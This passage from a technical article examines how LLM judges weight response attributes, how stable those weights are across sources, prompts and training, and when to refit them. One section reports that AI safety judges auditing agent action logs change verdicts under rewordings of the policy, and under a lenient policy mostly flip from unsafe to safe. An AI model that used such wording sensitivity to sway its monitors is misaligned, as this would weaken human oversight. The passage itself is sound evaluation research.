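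Cao and colleagues found more direct evidence that judges combine attributes differently. They looked at cases where two judges both had a clear verdict on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Requiring 40 clear verdicts instead of 20 reduced the 14.5% to 7.5%. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from attributes on which one judge had no clear verdict, although the stricter rule also selects easier cases.

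### What the order filter leaves out

An attribute verdict counted only if the judge gave the same answer in both orders. Otherwise, the attribute was coded as no difference in the regression. Between 27% and 64% of the verdicts were consistent across orders, depending on the judge.

Much of the agreement between judges depends on this filter. Judges that picked different winners agreed on 85.9% of the filtered attribute verdicts, but on only 69.5% when the researchers used a single order. On matched pairs of responses, single-order agreement was 76.5% for attributes and 76.7% for overall choices, so judges agreed no more about attributes than about winners. The claim that judges identify the same qualities but rank them differently therefore holds for clear differences but not for all differences, a limit that Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

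Someone who fits weights to one judge's verdicts should also refit them before switching to a cheaper model's verdicts. Replacing a judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered the accuracy of its regression from 82.2% to 79.9%, while keeping the weights and replacing the attribute verdicts lowered it to 73.9%. This difference doesn't show that attribute verdicts matter more than weights, because the first swap replaces 87 numbers and the second replaces a whole table of verdicts.

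A judge includes its prompt as well as its model. Mistral-Small-24B was the only model in the study whose largest positive weight, using the shared verdicts, was on formatting. It was also the only one that ran with an additional default system prompt, which Cao and colleagues mention as a possible reason it differed from the other judges.

The 21 judges include no Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so the results may not carry over to the judges that many developers use. The researchers also used Qwen3.5-27B's judgments to screen the pairs.

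### Much weaker evidence within one domain

The high reliabilities come from pooling all 17 sources, so they don't show that a judge's weights are the same in each. Both random halves contain the same mix of sources. If the eight-score judge scored equal numbers of school and research answers, the weight on completeness would be about 2 in each half. Reliability would be high even though the weight is 2.8 in one domain and 1.2 in the other.

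The weights were much less reproducible when Cao and colleagues fitted them separately for each source. The table shows seven of the 17 sources. The ceiling is based on agreement between two halves of the same judge's data.

| Source | Response pairs | Correlation between judges | Ceiling | Correlation ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4,000 | 0.175 | 0.780 | 0.22 |
| RewardBench | 4,481 | 0.393 | 0.702 | 0.56 |
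| HH-RLHF | 4,000 | 0.409 | 0.640 | 0.64 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,657 | 0.279 | 0.409 | 0.68 |
| Summarization | 4,000 | 0.127 | 0.395 | 0.32 |
| JudgeBench | 617 | 0.107 | 0.225 | 0.47 |
| IF-RewardBench | 807 | 0.108 | 0.193 | 0.56 |

Half of JudgeBench is about 300 pairs, far too few to estimate 87 weights. A judge's list of priorities on JudgeBench would look very different with a different sample of 617 pairs. The last column is unreliable for the same reason, because dividing a tiny correlation by a small and uncertain ceiling can give widely different values. Cao and colleagues don't state whether they applied the Spearman-Brown correction to these ceilings. If they didn't, correcting them would raise the range from 0.19–0.78 to 0.32–0.88, and the lower end would still be well below the pooled figures.

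MT-Bench has the highest ceiling, but it may be inflated because the 4,000 pairs come from only 80 questions. If a random split puts the same question in both halves, the halves will resemble each other more than two samples with no shared questions would. Splitting by question would avoid this.

Each of these figures compares different judges within the same source, so none of them shows whether one judge's weights stay the same across sources. To test that, one could fit a judge's weights separately on two sources, correlate them, and divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two ceilings. If the ceilings in the table are reliabilities, the correlation before this division would be only about 0.67 between RewardBench and HH-RLHF, even for a perfectly stable judge. Between JudgeBench and IF-RewardBench it would be about 0.21, which would be hard to tell from no relationship.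 Grouping the 87 attributes into perhaps ten broader criteria, chosen in advance, would make the test more informative.

The sources themselves do differ a great deal in what they reward. The wordier response matches the reference label 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated labels, and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, where many comparisons depend on correctness. Some of this difference comes from how the datasets were built. In the part of RM-Bench that Cao and colleagues used, every pair contains a plain good answer and a more elaborate bad one, and the longer response wins only 3.8% of the time. Fitting weights to those labels raised the judges' average accuracy from 65% to 94%. A large negative weight on length from this source would reflect how its pairs were built more than what makes a good answer.

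Cao and colleagues also point out that one list of weights per source can't represent a judge whose weights vary by question or whose attributes interact. They suggest this is one reason fine-tuning on all the training labels beat new weights for three of the four judges they tested.

### Rubrics and small changes of wording

A new prompt can change a judge's weights even when the responses stay the same. When Cao and colleagues gave four judges the six-attribute rubric described earlier, they also used cosine similarity to compare each judge's fitted weights with the weights that best explained the reference labels.

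| Judge | Similarity without the rubric | Similarity with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The rubric raised all four judges' accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, but it moved only two judges' weights much closer to the target. The similarities don't show how far the weights moved, so Llama-4-Scout's weights could have changed a lot without getting closer to the target.

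The attribute verdicts also predate the rubric, so some of these shifts may reflect a change in how the judge assessed the attributes.

These prompt changes are large, and their effect can depend on the domain. Stating the desired weights helped Weller and Barkett's models far more on court cases than on credit decisions. Bhat and Varma found that rubric structure explained about 17 times as much of the variation in how scores combined as model choice did.

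Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning should not change the weights. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested a similar idea. Its judges read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers reworded the policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and level of risk.

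The researchers also ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero and subtracted the share of verdicts that differed between runs. For comparison, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, a change that should alter verdicts.

| Judge | Changed between identical runs | Extra changes from equivalent rewrites | Extra changes from moving exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient |
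|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Equivalent rewrites had a clear effect on three of the four smaller judges, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, showed no extra changes. For every judge, the lenient policy changed over four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and almost all the changes it caused were from unsafe to safe. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless rewrites with comparable strength.

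They also report that between 18% and 43% of the smaller judges' changed verdicts were unreasonable, meaning an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear-cut case. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 31%, even though rewriting the policy caused no more changes than running it again, so this measure seems to include a lot of random variation.

A judge's robustness to rewording may depend on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest rewording effect under the main policy and the largest under a second policy. Even adding version numbers and review notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts (before subtracting random variation), mostly from safe to unsafe.

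A judge's verdicts can change while its weights stay the same. In a logistic regression, a more lenient policy could raise the intercept and leave every weight as it was, even though 60% of the verdicts changed. A small number of changed verdicts can also hide a large shift in weights. The cases that reveal a judge's priorities are those where the criteria conflict. If these make up 20% of a sample, and all the extra changes happen among them, changing 9% of all verdicts means changing 45% of the informative ones. To find out whether the weights changed, the researcher has to fit them separately under each wording.

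### How training changes the cues a model uses

A new version of a judge can have different weights even if the prompt and responses stay the same. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. For short chat messages, Laubrock applied the lens model with 34 text properties as cues, such as word length and the share of adjectives.

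G in the lens model equation measures the match between each model's weights and the valid ones, calculated here on texts held out from the regression. A negative G means the model treated signs of human writing as signs of AI writing. Before post-training, G was −0.53 for Qwen3 and between −0.28 and −0.04 for the other models in the analysis. After post-training, it was −0.61 for Qwen3, −0.49 and −0.58 for two Gemma models and −0.57 for Apertus, but it rose to +0.37 for OLMo 2. Four of these models ended up treating formal writing as a sign of AI, although the AI messages in this set were less formal than the students'.

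Training can reduce how much a judge relies on a cue. Before post-training, whether a hotel review was positive or negative explained 41% to 90% of the variance in the models' judgments of whether it was genuine. Afterwards, it explained 2% to 32% in every model except one. Five of the models also became less alike overall, with the average correlation between their judgments falling from 0.75 to 0.48. But among reviews with the same polarity, the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.52. These models relied less on one shared cue but became more similar in how they used the rest, which a single figure for agreement between judges would not have shown.

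Laubrock then trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 judgments of news articles mixed with 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some models the judgments had correct labels, and for others the labels were random. The table shows how often the trained model rated a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one. These percentages are converted from the study's measure of sensitivity, and guessing would give 50%.

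| Labels in training | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Random | 48% | 51% | 44% |

Correct labels helped the model on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made it worse than chance on chat messages, apparently because it applied what it had learned from news. Simple word-count classifiers trained on the same news also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A judge can therefore keep the same weights in a new domain and become much less accurate because the cues mean something different there. Even when the weights are stable, it is still necessary to check the judge against good labels.

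Prompt wording mattered here too. Post-training lowered the models' sensitivity on average, but only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type showed a decrease under all three prompts Laubrock tried. The study used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and no rubrics. The cue analysis is correlational, so a model that seems to rely on long words may be responding to something that accompanies them. The study is good evidence that training can change a judge's weights, but it doesn't show how much they change between two versions of a leading model.

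### When to estimate the weights again

It is better to decide when to refit the weights by what has changed since the last fit than by a fixed schedule. There is little reason to refit if the judge is a fixed copy of an open model and the prompt and kind of responses are the same. A model accessed through a provider's API needs regular checks, because every update in Sunkavalli's essay study changed the judge's severity.

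Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records the model version, the date of the audit and the settings. They recommend reporting it for the policy actually in use. A developer could attach such a card to a set of recovered weights and treat any mismatch with the current setup as a reason to test them again. Relevant changes include:

- a new model version, reasoning setting or system prompt
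- any edit to the rubric, including the order of the criteria, the scale and the place of exceptions
- a new source of item verdicts
- a new domain, language or type of question
- a large shift in how many responses meet each criterion

The interaction between criteria indicates how large a shift in the share of correct answers matters. In the eight-score example, every 10-point rise in that share adds 0.2 to the weight of completeness, so a developer who can accept an error of 0.4 in that weight should refit after a shift of 20 points. This is especially relevant when the judge's score is a training reward, because training is supposed to raise the share of correct answers.

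A small fixed set of responses can show whether a full refit is needed. It should include cases where the criteria conflict, such as 100 answers that are correct but unclear and 100 that are clear but wrong, all of them incomplete. The eight-score judge gives these groups scores of 5 and 3, a gap of 2 points. If an update lowers every score by half a point, the gap stays the same. If it instead adds half a point to the weight of clarity, the gap shrinks to 1.5. If the noise variance is 0.8, as in the earlier example, and the update affects responses within each group similarly, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 0.18, so a half-point drop would be easy to detect.

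This check takes 200 calls, so a developer using a hosted model can run it before every important round of evaluation. It covers only the trade-offs in the set, and a rubric with many criteria needs several such pairs of groups. If a gap moves by more than it does between repeated runs, the developer should collect new verdicts and scores and fit the weights again. A new domain needs its own fit, because answers from the old domain can't show how the judge treats the new material.
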